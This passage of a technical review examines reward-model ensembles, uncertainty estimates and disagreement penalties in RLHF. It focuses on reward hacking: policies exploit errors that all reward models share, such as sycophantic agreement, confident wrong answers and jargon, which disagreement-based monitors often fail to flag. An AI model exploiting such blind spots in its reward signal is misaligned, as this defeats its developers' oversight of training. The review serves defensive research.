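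Average disagreement can rise even when the ensemble misses some exploits, because an error shared by all members raises the mean score more than an equally large error by one member. A response that only one of five members overrates by 5 points gains 1 point in the mean, while a response that all five overrate by 2 points gains 2. Training against the mean therefore favors the second response, even though the members agree on it. A developer monitoring average disagreement could see it rise but get no warning about the most important exploit.

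### Do separately developed reward models share errors?

The ensemble members in *Helping or Herding?* shared an architecture, preference data, and a source of pretraining text. Reward models from different developers could plausibly make more varied mistakes.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models. Three came from the developer Skywork but had different base models, the pretrained networks that developers turn into reward models. The fourth came from AllenAI, and the fifth was an older model based on the DeBERTa network.

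All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging a correct answer also reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. In another test, when the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model otherwise got right, the reward models gave a higher score to agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

Length bias, by contrast, differed in direction between models. The DeBERTa model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics problems, while several newer models penalised them, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one. Fein and colleagues link this reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for length. An ensemble of old and new models might therefore disagree about a long correct answer and agree on a confident wrong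 one.

Models that share a tendency may, however, still fail on different responses. If the five models' errors on the user-agreement test were independent, all five would favour the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. Fein and colleagues report each model's error rate separately, so the true overlap is unknown.

The theoretical case for ensembles depends on having independent members. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows how averaging reduces reward hacking when the members are independent draws that approximate the true reward. An error that every member shares breaks this assumption.

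Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, directly measured how much judges' errors overlap. Their judges were language models prompted to choose the better of two responses, not trained reward models. Ten judges, made from five openly available models with two styles of prompt each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The variance of their average error was as high as that of only about 3.5 independent judges.

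More accurate judges had more overlap in their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, making the three together equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among judges from different providers as among three Gemini models from one provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as capability rises. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for accurate models but, unlike the Gemini comparison, found more overlap between models that share a developer or base architecture.

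Wrong benchmark labels could account for part of the 0.56. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 4% of the pairs. Each judge then appears about 92% accurate, and any two judges' apparent errors have a correlation of 0.46, even though their real errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for the ten weaker judges and found little change. But those judges were only about 63% accurate, so wrong labels could explain a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

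In a smaller test, Afrin and Shihab found a similar loss of independence among trained reward models, where an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. They measured error against another learned judge, so that judge's mistakes would also have looked like errors shared by the ensemble.

### Do different base models, data or objectives help?

Changing the base model changes a reward model's scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, with identical preference data and settings. They scored every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama reward models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma ones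 to words about love and relationships. The pretrained language models already differed in the same way.

More preference data narrowed the gap, but removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. Different base models therefore add variety that changing the fine-tuning seed probably would not. But neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer to that question. High disagreement here shows that the comparisons did not determine which response should score higher, and it does not show whether either response is bad.

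Changing the base model also doesn't remove errors that come from the preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models, two based on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the same Skywork collection. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness, and asked three people to compare the two versions in each pair. On average, the four models' choices conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for both jargon and vagueness. The rate was only about 15% for lists and similar formatting, which supports the suspicion that some of the lists in *Helping or Herding?* were not faults.

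Small imbalances in the training data seem to be partly responsible. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models with added examples in which the rejected response had the exaggerated feature. Conflict with human judgement fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. This is good evidence that changing the data can reduce a shared error, but someone has to identify the error first. Correcting one bias may also lead to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a length penalty can push a policy towards flattery or overconfidence.

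Changing the training objective helps less if the data remains biased. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three reward model designs intended to resist reward hacking, including RRM, which had been a strong competitor to Adv-RM. All three scored biased responses higher than unbiased ones, and reinforcement learning increased the bias with each.

Over-optimisation can occur even when the evaluators differ in both base model and developer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the average judgement of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, and a rising average does not prove that all four favoured the wrong answers. Still, the evaluators had not all been fine-tuned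 on the same preference dataset, so that cannot explain the failure.

Combining strong and weak evaluators reduces the overlap in their errors but can make the majority vote less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading commercial models and those of smaller open ones. A mixed group of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six commercial models alone. But the mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, while GPT, Claude and Grok together reached 93.3%. In a mixed group, much of the disagreement would come from weak members misjudging responses that the strong ones had scored correctly.

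## Can a cheaper ensemble or a single model give the same signal?

Combining reward models from different developers makes an ensemble more varied, but every member is then a full language model that must score every response. Researchers have tried to get the same signal from ensembles whose members share most of one network, or from a single reward model. In one direct comparison, a shared-network ensemble picked good responses as well as a full one did. It is less clear whether these methods detect errors equally well, because most studies compare them with each other rather than with full ensembles.

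### The cost of several full models

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three designs. Let $M$ be the number of parameters in the language model and $L$ the number in the output layer that produces the score. An ensemble of $K$ separate reward models has $K(M+L)$ parameters. If the members share one language model and differ only in their output layers, the ensemble has $M+KL$.

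The other design gives each member an adapter as well. An adapter keeps a large weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. This is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, thin matrices of width 16 have 131,072 weights to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. With $A$ parameters per adapter, the ensemble has $M+KL+KA$ parameters in total.

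For five members built on a network with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, the costs are roughly as follows.

| Design | Memory for weights | Passes through the large network per response |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | 70 GB | 5 |
| Separate output layers | 14 GB | 1 |
| Separate adapters and output layers | 14.2 GB | 5 |

The adapter figure assumes that the adapters add 1.25% to the network's parameters, the share that Zhai, Zhang and colleagues trained for a five-member ensemble in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024). Adapters save memory but not scoring time, because each one changes the network's internal calculations and so needs its own pass through the network.

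Each added reward model also adds training time. Based on figures from Bukharin and colleagues, training five would take almost as long as training one policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues were limited more by memory and could not load three full reward models during reinforcement learning. A developer with the resources for five models could instead use one larger model, which did about as well in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

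### Separate output layers

When members share a network, each computes its own score from the same list of features $z$ for a response. If the network produces the same features for an accurate quotation and an invented one, each member scores both equally. Disagreement can then show that the comparisons don't determine how to weigh the features, but not that the network lacks a feature it needs. Replacing each output layer with a small network lets members combine the features in more complicated ways, but doesn't change the features.

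Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the shared network together with its output layers instead of freezing it. This can improve the features, but all the output layers still use the same ones.

These ensembles can still be useful. Melo and colleagues used small output networks on a frozen language model to reduce the number of labels they needed, as did Dwaracherla and colleagues. But the ten output layers that Banerjee and colleagues trained differed mostly in arbitrary offsets, so a low-compute ensemble can show plenty of disagreement that carries little information.

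### Adapters

Adapters let ensemble members compute different features, though each member makes only a small change to the same pretrained network. Disagreement among the members could show that the preference comparisons don't determine which features to compute, but the members would probably share any gap or bias left by pretraining.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n selection from ensembles of three adapters and ensembles of three separate reward models. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, policies trained with adapters averaged 4.35 and those trained with separate output layers averaged 4.20. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the difference could be chance. Adapters alone had worked poorly, so the researchers first fine-tuned the whole shared network on one preference dataset and then trained the adapters on another. The members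 therefore also shared what the network had learned from the first dataset.

These tests measured the quality of the chosen or trained responses. Zhai and colleagues examined the disagreement itself and found that ordinary adapters gave poor uncertainty estimates. They suspected the ensemble members were too similar. One of the two thin matrices in each adapter starts at zero, so every adapter initially leaves the network unchanged.

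Their remedy rewards variety during training. They stack the other thin matrix from each member into one tall matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and raise the ratio

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{A}\|_*}{\|\mathbf{A}\|_F},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the matrix's singular values and the denominator is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that each of two members has a single row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the ratio is 1. If they are at right angles, it is about 1.41. The calculation adds to training time.

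Disagreement among ordinary adapters grew quickly as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose to 50. This made it hard to tell good responses from the over-optimised ones that appeared between about 50 and 100. Disagreement among the diversified adapters rose more gradually over the whole range. That is better for a warning signal, but it shows only that disagreement increases with distance from the starting policy, not that it identifies wrong scores. Each ensemble also trained its own policy, so their disagreement was measured on different responses.

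Making the members' weights differ does not guarantee that their scores will differ in a useful way. In the loss that Zhai and colleagues published, only the members' average has to fit the comparisons. If one member scores the right response 5 points above the wrong one and another scores it 1 point below, their average margin is 2, and the loss is the same as if both had a margin of 2. Members can therefore disagree about familiar responses, where disagreement should be low.

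The diversity term raised the accuracy of a five-adapter ensemble based on Llama2-7B from 71.0% to 72.0%. A single fully fine-tuned reward model reached 68.5%. With a much smaller network, the diversity term did not change accuracy.

### Dropout when scoring

With dropout, one trained network scores a response several times, each time with different random parts switched off, and the standard deviation of those scores replaces disagreement among separate models. This requires training only one model.

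What varies is how much the score relies on particular parts of the network, which is different from what the comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top z$. Dropout removes each feature with probability $p$ and scales up the rest to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the score is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \theta_i^2 z_i^2 .$$

The number of comparisons appears nowhere in this formula. It can matter only through the weights that training produced.

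In the earlier linear example, no comparison contrasts French with English, so the best-fitting weight on the French feature is zero. Dropout therefore assigns equal uncertainty to French and English responses of the same length, whereas the Bayesian formula makes the French response about five times as uncertain. A deep network won't necessarily fail this badly, because its weights rarely start or stay at exactly zero.

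### Four methods in one test

*RewardUQ* compared these cheap ensembles and the Bayesian linear model in a common test:

- 20 small output networks on a frozen language model;
- eight adapters, each with its own output layer;
- 20 random dropout patterns, applied just before the last layer of a language model trained directly on comparisons, whose change in each response's probability serves as the reward;
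- a Bayesian linear output layer on a frozen language model.

The study used language models from two related families. The Qwen3 models are general-purpose and ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with up to 8 billion, are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Adapters and dropout take more compute to train, so the researchers tested them only up to 4 billion parameters.

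They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and also trained it on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested all the trained models on RewardBench. Each method gave a response a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define an interval from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$. They counted a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses did not overlap. They set $\beta$ to 2 for the output networks and dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian layer.

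This definition of confidence is strict. Suppose five members score one response at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every member scores the first response 1 point higher, but the intervals overlap heavily, so the prediction counts as unconfident.

The main measure rewards predictions that are confident and right, and penalises those that are confident and wrong. If $w$ is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of all pairs ranked confidently and correctly or confidently and incorrectly, the ranking score is

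$$\frac{c_{\text{right}}}{w+0.2(1-w)}-\frac{c_{\text{wrong}}}{(1-w)+0.2w}.$$

Two invented reward models, both right on 80% of pairs, show a weakness in this measure.

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Right when confident | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective model | 40% | 5% | 89% | 0.34 |
| Always confident model | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.40 |

The model with no useful uncertainty gets the higher score. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by first discarding poorly calibrated settings, but the ranking still partly reflects accuracy.

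The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but the small output networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback. Model size and the starting network had the largest effects. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better when that model was already a reward model. When they started from an ordinary Qwen3 model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features. Gains from size levelled off, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence in larger models.

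Starting from a tuned network improves the ranking score but makes disagreement less informative. The network was tuned on 26 million earlier comparisons, about 400 times as many as in UltraFeedback, and every output network inherits any errors it learned from them. The output networks then differ only in how they fit UltraFeedback. The ranking score can therefore improve even if disagreement leaves more errors undetected.

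The study also has no ensemble of full reward models, so it can't show how much accuracy or warning a substitute loses. It left out policy training to keep the uncertainty estimates separate from the complications of reinforcement learning, so the ranking could change on responses that a policy has learned to write because they score well.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

A single reward model can also learn to predict how much ratings of a response vary. This measures aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty.

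In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, each model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. It learns from numerical ratings, not comparisons. For a rating $R$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the likelihood loss is, apart from a constant,

$$\log s+\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

In the likelihood version, the best value of $s^2$ is the average squared gap between the rating $R$ and the predicted mean $\mu$. That gap includes the model's own error as well as differences among raters, so $s^2$ can mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Another version draws a random score from the predicted distribution and trains on its squared error, which averages $(R-\mu)^2+s^2$. This loss is lowest when $s$ is zero, and in practice $s$ shrank to about 0.01. This version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 91.7 for the likelihood version, so the more accurate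 model had the less useful uncertainty estimate.

The researchers also trained three such models with different seeds and measured epistemic uncertainty by the largest gap between their scores. Both the predicted spread and the gap were much larger on multiplication problems, which stood in for unfamiliar inputs, than on examples from the training data. For both measures, discarding uncertain predictions raised accuracy on held-out comparisons. But the three multiplication problems printed in the paper all have correct answers, so a high value of either measure on them signals an unfamiliar input rather than a bad response.

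Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, predict quantiles of the ratings, such as the value that 90% of ratings should fall below. For that quantile, the loss is 0.9 if the prediction is 1 point below the actual rating and 0.1 if it is 1 point above. They use held-out ratings to choose how many neighbouring quantile ranges to join so that the interval contains at least 90% of ratings. A wide interval marks a response as uncertain.

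They compared this method with others by keeping the half of the test responses to which each method assigned the lowest uncertainty. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted ratings on the responses kept for each method.

| Method | Helpfulness (HelpSteer) | Overall quality (UltraFeedback) | Severity of harm (PKU-SafeRLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
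| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Quantile intervals | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The intervals had the lowest error on all three datasets. However, each method made its own predictions and chose its own half of the responses, so a low error could reflect accurate predictions as well as good uncertainty estimates. Some of the improvement can also come from choosing responses whose ratings are all similar. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble cut the error by two-thirds, but the share of the variation in ratings it explained rose only from 56% to 63%, compared with 79% for the intervals.

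The intervals' 90% guarantee holds only if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition, and Pan and colleagues warn that severe distribution shifts may make the method less reliable. They tested it on fixed datasets and did not train a policy. An interval can also be narrow on an unfamiliar response, because nothing in the model's training requires intervals to widen there.

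### Distance from the training data

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure unfamiliarity from the features in a reward model's last layer, which they write as $e(x,y)$. Like the detector that LeVine and colleagues built from raw scores, the method works with one existing reward model. Its uncertainty is

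$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M_D^{-1}e(x,y)},\qquad M_D=\lambda I+\sum_{i}e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over every response in the comparison data, preferred or rejected, and $b$ sets the scale. Uncertainty is low when a response's features point in directions that are common in the data. After a single calculation of $M_D^{-1}$, each response with 4,096 features needs about 17 million multiplications, which is tiny beside a pass through a network with 7 billion parameters.

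The formula resembles the one for the Bayesian linear layer, but the Bayesian formula sums over the *differences* between paired responses. Suppose there are 99 comparisons, each between two French responses, and $\lambda$ and $b$ are 1. The French feature's entry in $M_D$ is 199, so its uncertainty is only 0.07. In the Bayesian formula, the feature cancels in every comparison and its uncertainty is 1, because the comparisons contain no information about whether people prefer French to English. Both formulas are meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but $M_D$ measures familiarity with the responses themselves, while the Bayesian formula measures familiarity with the differences between them.

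Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward error is at most $U$ plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so the evidence for using $U$ in practice comes from their experiments. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from 13-billion-parameter gold models, with 30% of the labels deliberately corrupted. They then trained a policy without a KL penalty and recorded its responses every 10 steps.

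The distance measure rose as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward grew, on both dialogue and Reddit summaries. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less closely, especially on summaries, where it did not rise steadily, and using five models did not fix this. The gap tends to widen as training continues, so any signal that rises with time would also do well on this test. The test therefore does not show that distance identifies which responses have wrong scores.

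They also compared policies trained with the two signals, in both cases subtracting the uncertainty from each response's reward. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. If its verdicts conflicted or it called a tie, three people decided.

| Task | Prompts | Distance better | Tie | Ensemble better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 200 | 39.5% | 29.5% | 31.0% |
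| Reddit summaries | 100 | 64% | 8% | 26% |

The difference on summaries is too large to be chance, but the difference on dialogue could be. However, the distance method used scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while the ensemble averaged scores from smaller ones, so better scores could explain some or all of the distance method's advantage. Zhang, Ton and colleagues claim an advantage only over ensembles of similar total size, not over an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models.

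Another distance-based method, a Gaussian process fitted to 2,000 training examples, gave a false alarm. Its uncertainty on summaries rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, presumably because the responses had become less familiar, but the reward model's scores still matched the gold rewards during those steps.

### Can distance catch errors that every member makes?

Distance from the training data can reveal an unfamiliar response that an ensemble misses when the members agree only because they started alike. Suppose the training comparisons contain no French, and every member's weight on the French feature starts at zero and never changes. The members give identical scores to a French response, so their disagreement is zero even though the response is far from the training data. The summary experiment may contain cases like this, since the distance measure kept rising where the ensemble's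 disagreement did not. Zhang, Ton and colleagues did not check whether the ensemble members agreed on the responses that distance flagged.

The distance measure adds less information when ensemble members extend the same trend too far. In the earlier example of three members that overvalued length, disagreement grew tenfold when the extra length increased from 1 unit to 10. In a model with length as its only feature, the distance measure also grows tenfold. Either signal could trigger a warning, but neither would give the size of the error.

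The last layer's features must also reflect what is new about a response. A reward model learns features that help it predict preferences, and it may discard others. If a French summary and its English translation produce nearly the same features, the French one will look familiar even if the model was trained only on English. Zhang, Ton and colleagues suggest that also using earlier layers might give better estimates.

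Distance cannot detect errors that the reward model learned from the comparisons, because responses with those errors resemble the training data. About 8% of the dialogue replies used by Eisenstein and colleagues contained lists. A dataset of 100,000 such replies would include about 8,000 with lists, and a separate feature for lists would have an uncertainty of only about 0.01, with $\lambda$ and $b$ again set to 1. A policy could therefore put a list in every reply without raising the distance measure much. The same applies to flattery, jargon and confident wrong answers if they are common in the data, and more data of the same kind would lower the measured uncertainty further.

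## Does penalising disagreement during training prevent over-optimisation?

Developers usually lower the reward for an uncertain response, whether they measure uncertainty with an ensemble or by distance from the training data. In experiments with a gold reward model, penalising disagreement reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty stopped it. But much of the improvement came from averaging the reward models' scores, and the disagreement penalty added little when the reward models had learned from human preferences.

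### Rules for combining scores

The mean rule rewards the policy with the ensemble members' average score, regardless of how much the scores differ. The minimum rule uses the lowest score, so an overrated response gets a high reward only if every member overrates it. Two other rules subtract a penalty from the mean. One subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance, and the other subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation.

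Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 5, 3 and 1, and another scores of 2.5, 2 and 1.5. The models disagree more about the first response, which has a mean score of 3 and a variance of 4, than about the second, which has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25.

| Rule | Disputed response | Agreed response | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.00 | Disputed |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 1.50 | Agreed |
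| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 2.60 | 1.98 | Disputed |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 1.88 | Agreed |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.50 | Agreed |

The disputed response has a mean reward 1 point higher and a variance 3.75 higher, so the agreed response ranks above it once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.27. Preferring the agreed response gives up an apparent gain of 1 point, which is worthwhile only if the mean overestimates the disputed response by at least 1 point more than it overestimates the agreed one.

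The right $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so the ranking flips at half the previous $\lambda$. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this problem because the standard deviation doubles along with the scores.

The minimum rule is especially sensitive to offsets. If one member scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, that member will nearly always set the minimum, so the ensemble behaves like a single reward model. For this reason, Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median meaningless unless training first removes the offsets.

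### The gold-reward experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules in the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters. A starting policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. Human annotators often disagree on such choices, so the researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

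Each fine-tune ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different seeds. In most ensembles, each member had only 44 million parameters. The variance penalty divided by $K$ rather than $K-1$ when computing the variance, which only rescales $\lambda$.

For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500 responses per prompt. When the labels were correct, selecting by the mean score, by the minimum score or with a variance penalty all avoided over-optimisation. When labels were flipped, only selecting by the mean led to over-optimisation. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than those of single reward models, by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with flipped labels.

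For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm, which changes the policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum rule and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model and flipped labels, preventing over-optimisation required a KL weight of 0.2 and produced a much worse policy. The ensemble results also stayed stable when they extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

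With flipped labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of $\lambda=0.1$. The policy trained on the mean had therefore moved towards responses on which the members' scores differed more. The small rise under the penalty is less informative, because the penalty trains the policy to keep the variance low whether or not the scores are right.

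In the sample answers, the variance penalty reduced repetition but did not prevent a factual error. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model repeatedly called the airport "a major hub". The policy trained with the penalty named the right airport with less repetition, but placed it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. A reward model with 44 million parameters is unlikely to encode the airport's location, and disagreement among five such models is unlikely to flag the error.

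### How much comes from averaging?

The 2024 conference version of Coste and colleagues' paper includes win rates that separate the effect of averaging from that of the penalty. A win means the gold model scored the ensemble's response above one obtained with a single reward model, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

| Optimisation | Parameters per member | Labels flipped | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
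|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 25% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | None | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 25% | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 25% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 25% | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 44 million | None | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| PPO | 44 million | 25% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
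| PPO | 1.3 billion | 25% | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, averaging raised the win rate by 5 to 22 points, and the variance penalty added at most 4 more. The penalty mattered more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models, averaging gained less than 1 point and the penalty added 8. With the largest, averaging gained 6 and the penalty added 7. Reinforcement learning can move the policy to responses that the starting policy would almost never write, and one ensemble member's error is probably more damaging there.

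The results for 44 million parameters suggest that a stronger KL penalty can replace part of the disagreement penalty. The researchers gave each rule the KL weight that worked best for it. With flipped labels, that weight was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the variance penalty, and the win rates differed by less than 3 points. The PPO win rates varied by about 3 points depending on which single reward model served as the comparison, so small differences between rules are weak evidence that one is better.

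Zhai and colleagues found a larger effect with their ensemble of diversified adapters. On a summarisation task, training on the ensemble's mean still caused substantial over-optimisation, and adding an uncertainty penalty eliminated it. The penalised policy had a higher gold reward even though the reward models scored it lower.

### Why human preferences gave a less favourable picture

Eisenstein and colleagues compared four ways of combining scores from reward models trained on human judgements: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The differences were generally small, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The minimum and the standard deviation penalty did slightly better on Reddit summaries with smaller reward models, but the minimum was worse overall. They describe their conclusions as more negative than those of Coste and colleagues.

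The source of the labels is one likely reason for the difference in results. In a gold-reward experiment, the gold model's score defines quality, so if it scores lists highly, a policy that puts lists everywhere has improved by definition. Random label flips make the reward models less accurate, but they don't favour any particular feature, such as length. Human comparisons can contain a consistent tendency, such as the slight preference for longer summaries that all of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models seem to have learned. A disagreement penalty does little to correct an error that every model in the ensemble shares.

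The two studies also differed in how hard they optimised. Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64 responses, which gives a KL divergence of at most 3.2, while Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500, which gives up to 8.4. A penalty has less over-optimisation to correct when the policy stays closer to its starting point. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each KL weight, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the reward and KL divergence during a run. No experiment has changed only the labels, so it is unknown how much of the difference in results they explain.

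### Moving less where the models disagree

A variance penalty makes a disputed response look worse. Banerjee and colleagues instead leave its score unchanged and make it more costly for the policy to change that response's probability. Their 2025 method multiplies each response's KL term by the variance of its scores:

$$r(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} .$$

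A later version, which Banerjee and colleagues call risk-aware policy optimisation (RAPO), puts the variance into the reward instead. It replaces the score with

$$S(x,y)=w_y\,\big(r(x,y)-c_x\big),\qquad c_x=\frac{\sum_{y'} w_{y'}\,r(x,y')}{\sum_{y'} w_{y'}},$$

where the weight $w_y$ is 1 divided by the variance of the response's scores.

Subtracting $c_x$, a weighted average of the scores for the prompt, ensures that adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.

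Suppose a policy chooses among the disputed response, the agreed response, and a third response with a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. If the update limits only the total squared change in probability, each response's probability changes in proportion to its score minus the ordinary average. With variance weighting, the change is proportional to $S$ instead. Both the ordinary average and $c_x$ are 1.67.

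| Response | Score | Variance | Ordinary change | Variance-weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 3 | 4 | +1.33 | +0.33 |
| Agreed | 2 | 0.25 | +0.33 | +1.33 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | −1.67 | −1.67 |

Both updates lower the third response's probability by the same amount. The ordinary update moves most of that probability to the disputed response, while the weighted update moves most of it to the agreed one.

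In a 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues prove that, among quadratic limits on the size of a policy update, the one weighted by the covariance of the noise in the reward scores gives the lowest risk. Risk here is the probability that the trained policy's true expected reward is no higher than the starting policy's. The proof assumes that the scores equal the true rewards plus normally distributed noise with a known covariance, and that the update is too small to reduce any response's probability to zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement, and they note that the ordinary update may achieve a higher true reward when the scores are close to the true rewards.

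The method assumes that the noise has a mean of zero, which rules out errors that the reward models share. If all the reward models overrate a response by 2 points and agree closely, its variance is low and the method moves the policy further towards it. Variance weighting could therefore make shared errors more harmful than an ordinary KL penalty would, because the ordinary penalty restrains the policy equally for all responses.

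Language models also can't meet the small-update condition, because a long response has such a tiny probability that the permitted update is too small for a computer to represent. RAPO instead uses the weighted scores with PPO's ordinary KL penalty. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to this version, so the evidence for it is empirical.

To test it, Banerjee and colleagues trained 20 output layers on one shared network with 1 billion parameters, using 9,691 human comparisons. They trained each policy on the score from one output layer and calculated the variance from the other 19. They then judged the policies with the same kind of gold model that Coste and colleagues had used. The table shows how often the trained policy failed to beat its starting point at the smallest and largest KL limits tested.

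| Policy | KL limit | Ordinary PPO | Score − 0.1 × variance | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The variance penalty barely helped, but RAPO reduced the risk substantially, especially with the larger policy. A heavier variance penalty might have helped more, since the $\lambda$ of 0.1 was a fifth of the value Coste and colleagues used in their win-rate comparison. Disagreement among output layers on one network may also be less useful than disagreement among separately fine-tuned models.

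The RAPO result also needs some caution. Risk measures only whether a policy improved, not by how much. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated the Qwen test with five output layers, RAPO still had the lowest risk at every KL limit, but ordinary PPO's risk at the smallest limit rose from 27.7% to 48.2%. Ordinary PPO doesn't use the variance, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in which output layers supplied the rewards.

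### An effective reward from a distribution

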